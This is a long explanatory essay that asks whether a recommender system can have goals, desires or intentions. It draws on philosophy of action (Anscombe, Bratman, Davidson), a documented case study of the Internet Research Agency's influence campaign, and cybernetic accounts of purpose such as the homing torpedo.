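# Can a Recommender System Want Anything? Intention, Goals and Side Effects

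## Intention, desire, goal, function and side effect

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that predicts how a user will respond to items such as posts or videos and chooses which to show and in what order. Its objective is the quantity that its developers train or build it to increase, such as predicted watch time. Whether such software can have goals, desires or intentions is a question for the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason.

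The question matters in practice because very different processes can produce the same result. A foreign government agency might post inflammatory messages to set a country's citizens against one another. A social media feed might rank posts by the clicks and comments they are likely to draw, and so show the same citizens more inflammatory posts, written by their own neighbours. Either way, the public ends up angrier. The agency meant this to happen, but people disagree about whether the word "meant" applies to the feed at all.

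That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "It happens to do that", "it is for that", "it is trying to do that" and "it wants that" are four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

### Effects and functions

A refrigerator's function is to keep food cold. It also hums and slightly warms the kitchen, but these are mere effects, because they play no part in explaining why anyone has a refrigerator. A function is what a thing is for, in the sense that doing it explains why the thing exists or persists. The philosopher Larry Wright put this into a two-part formula in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Cooling meets both conditions, but humming meets only the second. Noses usefully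 hold up spectacles, but this effect fails the first condition because it doesn't explain why people have noses.

Wright's account allows for malfunction. A refrigerator that no longer cools can be called broken because cooling is still the reason it is there. Robert Cummins's rival account of 1975 does not allow for this, because it defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of the larger system, whatever the reason the part is there. On that definition, a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping. Cummins's method can describe how a part of an organism contributes to disease, and it could equally assign a feed's ranking system a function in making the public angry. On Wright's account, making people angry is a function of the ranking system only if the system is there, or has stayed, because it makes people angry. Wright's sense of function is therefore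 the useful one for asking whether an outcome is an accident.

Critics such as Christopher Boorse thought Wright's formula too broad, and many philosophers of biology have since tied functions to natural selection. Hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, so natural selection favored hearts for their pumping, and the thumping noise was a side effect. This narrower theory does not obviously cover software, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Justin Garson has extended it to traits that an organism acquires and retains within its lifetime. Training a recommender looks similar at first glance, since it keeps the adjustments that raise the objective.

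### Goals

A doorstop has a function but no goal. If someone kicks it aside, it stays where it landed and the door swings shut. A goal is an outcome that a whole system steers towards, changing its behaviour when circumstances change. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature roughly constant by shivering when the air is cold and sweating when the air is hot.

Goals and functions require different kinds of evidence. We find a thing's function by looking into its past to learn why it is there, while we find its goal by putting an obstacle in its way and watching what it does next. A thing's goal can differ from its function. For example, a mountaineer steers persistently towards the summit, although reaching summits is not a mountaineer's function as an organism.

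### Desires

A desire is a mental state of wanting something, though theories differ on what it takes to have one. A child can want it to snow tomorrow even though nothing she does could make snow more likely, so a desire need not involve steering toward an outcome. Steering also doesn't require a desire, since shivering helps keep body temperature steady whether or not anyone wants it to.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern philosophy of action, used a shopping trip to distinguish practical thought from thought that only records facts. A shopper goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in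 "direction of fit". Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. The comparison also suggests that a system that merely steers might lack anything like the shopper's list, which represents the outcome before it exists.

### Intentions

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, which guides planning and rules out conflicting plans. For example, a person who intends to catch the 7.40 train sets an alarm and turns down a late dinner. Someone can want to catch the train, even badly, without being committed to catching it.

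Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the standard argument for distinguishing desire from intention. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. Bratman's explanation is that people settle on plans in advance to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and a plan can do this only if all of it is possible given what the planner believes. Desires do not have to meet this condition, and most people have many that conflict.

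The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports wide agreement that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved to try. A person who visits a dull relative out of duty wants to go only in this sense. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. On Bratman's view, even the strongest desire does not amount to an intention, because an intention also tends to persist without constant reconsideration and sets a problem for further reasoning. Someone who intends to catch a train, for example, has to work out how to get to the station.

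An older tradition, which some recent philosophers have revived, treats intention as a combination of desires and beliefs rather than a separate state. If this view is right, a system with the appropriate desires and beliefs would also have intentions, whereas on Bratman's view it would also need something that works as a plan.

### Side effects

A side effect is an outcome that is neither the end pursued nor a means to it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A man who mows his lawn at eight on a Sunday morning may know that he will wake the neighbours, but waking them is still a side effect. Side effects are defined by contrast with an end, not as a further step up from intention, so an effect can be a side effect only where there is an end.

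The distinction between intended effects and side effects has its longest history in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The death toll may be the same and equally certain in both cases, but the deaths are a means in the first plan, which fails if the civilians survive, and a side effect in the second, which does not.

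In a recommender feed, it is hard to tell a means from a side effect. Suppose that angry people comment more. A ranking system might favour inflammatory posts because they make people angry and the anger produces comments, which would make the anger something like a means. Or it might favour them because such posts have drawn comments before, without registering anger at all. The two cases would look much alike from outside. Ethicists face a similar difficulty with people, which they call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to the chosen means that ethicists have no agreed principle for deciding whether the agent intended them or merely foresaw them.

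In ordinary speech, people can do something "intentionally" without intending it. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and goes on pumping. He wants only his wages, but many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally. The case is relevant to people who run a feed, if they learn that it harms its users and leave it running.

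Bratman separates the two notions with a different argument. A player tries two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying both is sensible because it improves his odds of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target through skill, in just the way he was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If he therefore *intended* to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Since the player was not being irrational, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target, and intended only something less, such as giving each game a try. Hugh McCann objected that this adds intention-like states unnecessarily, and that one could instead relax the demand for consistency in unusual cases. On either view, the fact that someone did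 something intentionally is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems.

Research by Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they think it is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a case that readers can use to test themselves. A runaway trolley will kill one worker if someone diverts it. Many people who would call the death a side effect when the diversion saves five lives would call it intended when the diversion saves a rare wildflower, though the worker's death contributes nothing to either rescue. Anyone who deplores a feed's effects on the public will probably be inclined to call those effects intended for the same reason.

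### Two senses of "intentional"

In everyday English, "intentional" means done on purpose. In the philosophy of mind it often means being *about* something, a sense that comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. A fear of spiders is about spiders, and a belief that the shop is shut is about the shop. Both are intentional in Brentano's sense, even though people don't fear spiders on purpose. An intention to catch a train is also intentional in this sense, because it is about catching a train, but intentions are only one of many kinds of mental state that are about something.

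A recommender's stored estimate that a certain user will watch a certain video might count as being about that user, but that would not mean the recommender does anything on purpose. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Its name uses "intentional" in Brentano's sense of being about something.

### Explaining behaviour by its outcome

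A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end) accounts for something by the outcome it serves. Such explanations have a doubtful reputation in science, partly because they seem to make a later event responsible for an earlier one, and partly because they seem to assume a mind. The selection theory of functions answers the first objection by explaining that today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. The best reply to the second comes from research on infants.

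*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) begins with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "To get to the other side" refers only to a future state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a mental state the chicken had before it set off, though the two answers sound interchangeable.

Their experiments suggested that infants may manage with answers of the first kind. Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight path. They seemed to expect the shortest available route to the same end rather than the same movement. Csibra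 and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. It relates an action, an end state and the physical constraints on getting there. The action makes sense if it is the most reasonable way to reach the end, given the constraints. All three are states of the world as the infant sees it, so the infant does not need to suppose that the circle wants or believes anything.

The teleological stance fails when someone acts on a mistake. Searching an empty drawer is not a reasonable way to get one's keys, so a woman who does this makes sense only if the observer credits her with a false belief about where they are. Crediting an agent with beliefs and desires also gives the observer more ways to influence it. Besides putting up a barrier, which the teleological stance already allows, the observer can inform the agent or plead with it.

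As a theory of child development, this is less secure than the experiment makes it look. Csibra and Gergely admit that they cannot rule out that the infants attributed mental states. *Teleological understanding of actions*, a later chapter of theirs, cites evidence that even seven-month-olds can represent what others believe. Either way, it is logically possible to explain and predict behaviour in terms of a goal without positing a desire.

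The experiment also shows that a goal can make sense of what a thing does even when the thing has no goal. Infants attribute goals to boxes and balls as well as to people, though perhaps more easily to familiar agents than to unfamiliar ones. Here they attributed one to a drawn circle, which had no goal and went wherever the animators had sent it. In one version of the test, it jumped when there was no obstacle in its way.

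### Three questions about a recommender

"Can a recommender want anything?" combines three questions, about goals, desires and intentions. A recommender has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. It has a desire if something in it counts as a mental state of wanting. An intention requires a commitment that shapes its later choices and excludes conflicting plans. If the usual view of intention is right, a recommender that intends something also desires something. Showing that it has a goal doesn't settle whether it has desires or intentions.

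Philosophers already debate the corresponding questions about AI in general. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* distinguishes theories of agency that require mental representations, such as a desire for coffee that sends a person to the cupboard, from theories that require only that a system behave as an agent would. Popa's own view is that AI systems can pursue goals, but that people set them. For example, an app that monitors mental health might overestimate the risk of self-harm whenever the signs are ambiguous. This is sensible because its designers want people to seek help, and the app's workings alone would not explain it. That is a good reason to hold the designers responsible, which is Popa's main concern, but it does not show that the app has no goal. A courier, for example, steers towards a destination that the customer chose.

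Each question also has to specify a particular outcome. A recommender might have the goal of increasing watch time but no goal concerning anyone's anger, or it might steer towards changing its users because changed users watch more.

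## A state that meant to influence: the Internet Research Agency, 2014 to 2018

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid people to pose as other people on social media. Much of its internal paperwork has become public, so researchers do not have to guess the company's intentions from its effects.

The main document is the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, in which a grand jury charged the agency, two companies that funded it and thirteen Russians. An indictment contains allegations, not a court's findings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume appeared in 2019, reached much the same conclusions. Its account is not fully independent, because the committee often cites the indictment and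 the 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought it. But the committee also used data from Facebook and Twitter and interviews that former employees gave to journalists.

### What the agency did

The agency registered as a company in July 2013 and employed hundreds of people, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis and finance. By April 2014, according to the indictment, it had set up a department for the American public, which staff sometimes called the "translator project". More than eighty people worked there by July 2016. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts, funded the agency through his Concord companies. In September 2016 the agency asked Concord for over 73 million roubles (about $1.25 million) for that month's operations in the United States, Russia and other countries. In *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna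 Khusyaynova*, FBI agent Holt (2018) puts spending for 2016 at about $12 million, based on the accounts of the project's chief accountant.

The agency's work was routine. One employee told a journalist that each shift she had to produce five political posts, ten non-political ones and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts. Staff on the American project invented American personas, worked shifts matched to US time zones and used lists of US holidays. They ran Facebook pages for opposed audiences, such as "Secured Borders", "Blacktivist", "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America". One of their Twitter accounts posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and drew more than 100,000 followers. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted over 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts by the agency. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's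 material on its platform. Its recommendation software sometimes suggested the agency's pages to people who followed similar ones.

Some of the agency's work took place offline. In May 2016 its group "Heart of Texas" advertised a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another of its groups, "United Muslims of America", advertised a demonstration in support of Islamic knowledge at the same place and time. Both crowds came and shouted at each other. The advertising cost $200. In August the agency organised rallies for Donald Trump across Florida and paid one American to build a cage on a truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

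The agency hid its work by connecting through servers in the United States and opening payment accounts with stolen American identities. Concord recorded its payments to the agency as software support. In September 2017, after Facebook had reported Russian advertising, an employee wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues were covering their tracks. She added that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

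### Which facts are evidence of intention

The posts are weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because plenty of Americans wrote angry posts about immigration and the police without any plan to divide the country. Counting posts doesn't help much either. Only about 7% of the agency's Facebook posts and 6% of its tweets named Trump or Clinton, yet the Senate Intelligence Committee warns against concluding that the agency took little interest in the election. Harmless posts built an audience for the few election posts. In late October 2016, the agency's "Army of Jesus" page posted lines such as "Rise and shine-realize His blessing!" On 1 November it claimed that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional posts.

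The secrecy doesn't prove an intent to influence either, because people running a purely commercial fraud would also have hidden their identity. The agency did charge American merchants $25 to $50 for a promotional post on its popular pages, but those fees were too small to explain spending a million dollars a month.

The best evidence of intent is in documents where the agency set a goal in advance and told staff to pursue it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, by May 2014 the agency's strategy had the stated goal of spreading distrust of the candidates and of "the political system in general". The agency ordered staff to create "political intensity" by supporting radical groups and dissatisfied users. In a February 2016 outline, it told them to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary and the rest", sparing only Trump and Bernie Sanders. That September, a reviewer criticized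 the person who ran "Secured Borders" for publishing too few posts against Clinton and called it "imperative" to publish more.

A former employee gave a similar account in an interview that the Senate Intelligence Committee quotes. He said "Our task was to set Americans against their own government", and that the aim was not to make them like Russia. The committee also obtained a message in which an employee described opening champagne the morning after the election, when "the most important result of our work arrived". This is good evidence that the staff wanted Trump to win, but weaker evidence that they had intended it, since people also celebrate results they merely hoped for.

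### Three accounts of acting intentionally

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if one can properly ask the person "why?", meaning to ask for a reason and not just a cause. The question does not apply if the person did not know she was doing the thing, or did it involuntarily, as when sneezing. When it does apply, the answer usually describes the same action more broadly, and one can ask "why?" again.

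The documents suggest that an employee who typed a cheerful line about Jesus would have done so to attract Christian followers, so that they would trust the page, believe its later posts about Clinton and turn against her. A churchgoer might have typed the same words just to encourage other Christians. The post itself would not show this difference in reasons.

The employee might also have said that he did it for the money, which was about 45,000 roubles a month (roughly $700) for some staff. Anscombe's man at the pump could say this too, but he would have earned the same wages for pumping clean water. The agency paid its employees to influence readers, and their morning instructions set out the conclusion that readers should reach. The employee therefore intended to influence readers as a means to his wages, even if he did not care about American politics.

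Donald Davidson thought that a chain of reasons doesn't show which reason a person acted on. A woman in a hot room may have a good reason to open the window, but open it only because she wants to shout to a friend in the street. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her action. On his account, someone acts intentionally when a desire for some outcome, together with a belief that the action will promote it, causes the action in the right way.

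To apply this to the agency, one has to show that its beliefs and desires affected what it did. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a case that comes close. In about June 2016, employees posing as Americans talked to an activist in Texas, who advised them to focus on "purple states", which either party might win. After that, the agency's staff commonly spoke of targeting purple states when they directed their work, and in August they held the rallies in Florida. So the staff already had the desire, acquired a new belief, and then changed their behaviour to fit. The advice may have mattered less than this suggests, because Florida was an obvious choice anyway, but the sequence is what one would expect if the belief was a cause.

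The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the man's fall, but he did not drop him intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is. Nothing like this happened in Florida, where staff bought advertisements, recruited helpers and paid for costumes over several weeks.

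In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman looks instead at what an intention does after someone has formed it. He argues that it leads the person to work out how to carry it out and to rule out conflicting plans. He argues that it also guides their conduct, so that they keep track of how things are going and adjust.

The agency intended to influence Americans while posing as Americans, and it worked for years on the many practical problems this raised. In June 2014 two employees toured the United States for three weeks to gather intelligence, after discussing "evacuation scenarios" in case something went wrong. In 2015 the agency used a Facebook post to offer free hot dogs in New York, to test whether it could bring real people onto the street, and people came.

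The filter is easiest to see in the topics the American department avoided. Other employees spent their days praising Vladimir Putin on Russian forums. According to a former employee, the American department was not allowed to promote Russia or Putin, because the agency thought Americans do not normally talk about Russia. Praising Putin might have served Russia's interests in general, but it conflicted with the plan to pass for American.

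Filtering also helps to show which outcomes the agency intended. Just after the election, it organised a rally in New York against Trump at about the same time as a rally to support him. It would have had no reason to organise the rally against him if its only aim had been to help him, but both rallies make sense if the aim was discord. Before the election, though, the agency's material was almost always favourable to Trump and hostile to Clinton. Even a July 2016 rally titled "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims" fits this pattern, because the organisers recruited someone to hold a sign with a quotation, attributed to Clinton, praising sharia law. Most likely, the agency intended both to help Trump and to sow discord, and the two aims did not conflict for most of 2016.

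The agency tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience size, and reviewers told staff how to make their posts look more authentic. This is good evidence that the aim of building an audience guided the agency's conduct, but on its own it would not show what the agency wanted the audience for, since any advertiser tracks the same numbers.

### What the agency intended and what it only foresaw

Bratman's roles can also separate an intended outcome from one a person merely expects. Bratman applied them to the two bomber pilots. If the civilians leave the area, the pilot who means to terrorise has to work out where they have gone, but the pilot attacking a factory does not, even though he had been certain they would die.

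The agency's work made Americans angry with one another, at least outside the Islamic centre in Houston. It also made money for Facebook, because the agency's pages and advertisements kept people reading and commenting on the site, and Facebook earns its income by selling advertising shown to its users. Even without documentary evidence, it is clear that the agency's managers could have foreseen this profit.

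By Bratman's three tests, the agency intended to make people angry, and Facebook's income was a side effect. The agency looked for ways to produce anger, studying which subjects divided Americans and arranging for opposed groups to meet. It avoided plans that would have calmed people down, so neither Houston advertisement mentioned the other demonstration. It also checked how people responded. There is no evidence that the agency looked for ways to raise Facebook's income, rejected a plan because it would have lowered that income, or checked Facebook's accounts. If Facebook had lost money on every one of the agency's followers, the agency would have had no reason to change anything.

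Other outcomes are harder to classify as intended or as side effects. The agency also paid a Black activist about $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park. The Senate Intelligence Committee finds strong evidence of a general intent to promote discord, but says the specific objectives behind such activities are unclear. Perhaps the classes were meant to recruit people for later use, or to heighten fear of the police. Without knowing the plan, we can't tell which of the classes' effects were intended.

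### Can an agency or a state intend anything?

The phrase "the agency intended", used so far without comment, needs explaining because intentions seem to belong to people. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can literally have intentions. They define an agent as anything that has states representing how the world is, states representing how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group organised in the right way can meet these conditions. To act as one agent, it also needs reasonably consistent views, and List and Pettit show that voting does not guarantee this consistency.

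Three hypothetical managers must decide whether to hold a rally. They agree to hold it if and only if a crowd will come and the staff can hide who organised it. They vote on each point separately.

| | Will a crowd come? | Can staff hide who organised it? | Hold the rally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

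Each manager's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority holds that both conditions are met, that a rally should take place if both are met, and that no rally should take place. List and Pettit proved that when questions are connected in this way, no voting procedure can meet four demands at once: accept any consistent set of views from the members, give every member equal weight, settle every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent result.

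A group that wants to act coherently must give up one of these demands. The managers could vote only on the two conditions and let those votes decide whether to hold the rally. The rally would then go ahead, although two of the three managers think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude to a question can differ from its members' attitudes to it. The group's attitudes still depend entirely on what its members think and do, but no one can work out the group's attitude to a question just from the members' attitudes to that question. To predict what the group will do next, it may be more useful to ask what the group has decided than what most of its members believe.

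Others reply that only individuals intend. Kirk Ludwig, for example, analyses claims about what a group intends as claims about what its members intend. In the voting case, each manager intends to go along with the procedure, and each then intends to do a share of the work on the rally. The group has no further intention of its own. The vote shows that people can jointly carry out a plan that most of them dislike. This reply seems right that only the members have the mental states, but the group's decision is still just as useful for predicting what happens next.

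The agency is an easier case than the three managers because it did not run on votes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Prigozhin approved and supported its operations and regularly met its general director. A group can be as consistent as the one person who decides for it, and an individualist can say that Prigozhin and a few managers had the intention. List and Pettit's view is more useful for explaining how the plan lasted. The American department changed heads during its first year or so but kept its strategy, in written plans that new staff could follow. On both views it is true that the agency intended to divide Americans, but they disagree about what makes it true. Courts that try companies face a version of the same dispute.

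The Russian state's intention is harder to show than that of the agency's managers. The managers' own instructions are evidence of what they intended, but the public case about the state rests more on inference. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency acted at the direction of the Kremlin, citing Prigozhin's close ties to Putin and the fit between the agency's work and Russia's other interference. Putin denied knowing about the operation, and the committee called the denial false. The published report blacks out much of the surrounding text, so readers cannot fully check the committee's reasoning.

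### Whether it worked

The agency's intention to change people's minds is well documented, but that does not show that it changed any. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for a change in 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account details with researchers. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion tweets posted over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's own lists to identify those from the agency.

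One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to the agency's tweets, and ten per cent for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the material mainly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of the agency's tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

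Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after on eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and on how far apart the two candidates seemed. People with more of the agency's tweets in their feeds did not shift measurably more than others. The estimated relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations for positions on issues and 0.06 for the perceived gap between the candidates. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. For all but one of the eighteen outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

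They found no effect on voting either. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Trump's narrowest winning margin in the states he needed was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. The top of the interval is close to that margin, but the estimate covers only Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, and Clinton would have had to win other states too.

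The study did not randomly assign people to see the tweets, and the researchers knew which tweets were available in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They also studied only Twitter, although the agency's posts drew far more engagement on Instagram. Most importantly, the agency's stated goal was distrust of the political system, which the survey did not measure. The results are good evidence that the agency's tweets did not change many votes, but much weaker evidence about their effect on trust.

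Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so leading them to doubt the election. Davidson discussed a case with a similar structure. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man caused the death he wanted, yet it is odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally, because it didn't happen the way he planned. If Americans lost trust because they discovered the agency, the agency got its result in much the same way, unless somebody in Moscow had counted on discovery, which the staff who destroyed their emails evidently had not.

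### A front with honest researchers, 2026

Prigozhin reportedly died in 2023, but Russian operations of this kind have continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The campaign OpenAI described in August promoted a supposed institute of experts based in Israel. *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, and that few people saw most of the campaign's social media posts.

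In October OpenAI reported a more elaborate operation in Latin America. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news story about one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to Bandera's supporters. This is clearer evidence of an effect than anything Eady and colleagues found, though it concerns one politician's remark, not public opinion.

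The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and those reports are unreliable about results. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them. The same caution applies to the champagne in St Petersburg. Internal documents are good evidence of what people were trying to do, but employees have reasons to exaggerate what they achieved.

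The operation also ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which hired local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI concluded that they did not know who they were working for. Asked Anscombe's question, one of these researchers would have said that they were interviewing an expert to write a report, and writing the report to inform its readers, and would have given no further purpose. Only the operators who hired them intended the work to help a Russian campaign. The researchers did not know about the campaign, so they could not have foreseen that they would help it.

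## The thermostat and the homing torpedo: purpose without a mind

The managers of the Internet Research Agency wrote down what they wanted before their staff started work on it. A thermostat has no written plan and cannot explain why it acts, but it too produces a particular result and corrects for interference. During the Second World War, engineers built weapons that corrected their course to hit moving targets, and three scientists concluded that such machines have purposes of their own.

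### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed describing a thing's behavior by what it changes in its surroundings and which outside events change it, ignoring its materials and internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

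"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Many machines don't meet this definition. A clock has a function and runs in an orderly way, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A person can aim a gun, but hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A homing torpedo does meet the definition, because its own mechanism steers it towards the target.

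A simple torpedo of this kind has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose. Call the loudness of the ship's engines L at the left microphone and R at the right. The difference between them is the torpedo's error, and a motor turns the rudder in proportion to it:

rudder angle = k × (R − L)

A positive angle steers the torpedo to the right, and k sets how sharply it reacts. If the ship lies to the right, R is larger than L and the torpedo turns right. As it turns toward the ship, L and R become more equal and the rudder straightens. If the ship then swerves, L and R become unequal again and the torpedo follows. The torpedo's designers did not need to know what course the ship would take.

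Engineers call this negative feedback, because each action changes the incoming signal so that the remaining error shrinks. The chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* in *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, explains the principle with a toilet tank. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float, which closes the valve. A thermostat controls temperature in the same way. Positive feedback increases the error instead and drives a system to extremes, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

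Overcorrection is a characteristic failure of negative feedback. If k is too large, the torpedo overshoots and swings wider with each correction until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that people with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have the same trouble. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This was their best evidence that one analysis could cover both machines and organisms, since they had used a fact about machines to form a hypothesis about brains.

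They also distinguished purposeful behaviour that relies on prediction from the kind that does not. An amoeba moves towards where the source of a stimulus is now, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. The torpedo with two microphones is like the amoeba, but one that worked out the ship's speed and aimed ahead of it would be like the cat.

None of this requires a future event to cause a present one, because the sound that moves the torpedo's rudder is already in the water before the ship is destroyed.

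### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked almost every term in the definition. One complaint was that the definition lets an observer find purpose nearly anywhere. Taylor took "correlation" in its ordinary sense of a mutual relationship, and almost everything ends up in some relationship to something. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on the history of such theories, recounts two of Taylor's examples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January would become purposeful by breaking, because its final condition coincides with the new year. A roulette wheel would become purposeful if someone added a weight to one side.

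Taylor also argued that people can seek what does not exist. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, but there was no Grail to send them signals or stand in any relation to them. Even the torpedo raises a version of this problem, because its purpose is surely to destroy the ship, and the ship's destruction is not an object whose sound it could detect.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They accepted that a weighted roulette wheel could count as purposeful and, according to Nahas, revised their scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of the wheel or a compass needle. They also insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. Their example was a car that follows a man down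 a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls guided the car instead of a driver.

Taylor answered that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, though either may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On this view, the driver has a purpose but the automatic car does not.

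The car example illustrates goals well but intentions poorly. The pedestrian has the same reason to expect the car to follow him round a corner whoever or whatever is steering. But he might plead with a human driver, and that driver might have given up other plans for the evening to be there.

The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already suggested an answer to the Grail problem in 1918. Someone may hunt for a pin in a room that contains none, but the search still relates to a pin as a key relates to a lock it would fit if the lock existed. In the same way, a torpedo fired into an empty sea would turn towards a ship if one were there. A goal can therefore consist in what a system would do in various circumstances, even if the goal object does not exist. Perry doubted that simple self-correction was enough for purpose. He thought talk of means and ends made sense only for creatures that learn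 which actions work, a requirement that Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin later developed in different ways.

### Marbles, pendulums and the Sun

Taylor's first objection has proved harder to answer. Later defenders of the feedback approach, including the philosopher Ernest Nagel, replaced the vague "correlation" with two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise stop it from reaching that end. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys compensate by changing how fast they remove water, and the muscles by changing how fast they release it.

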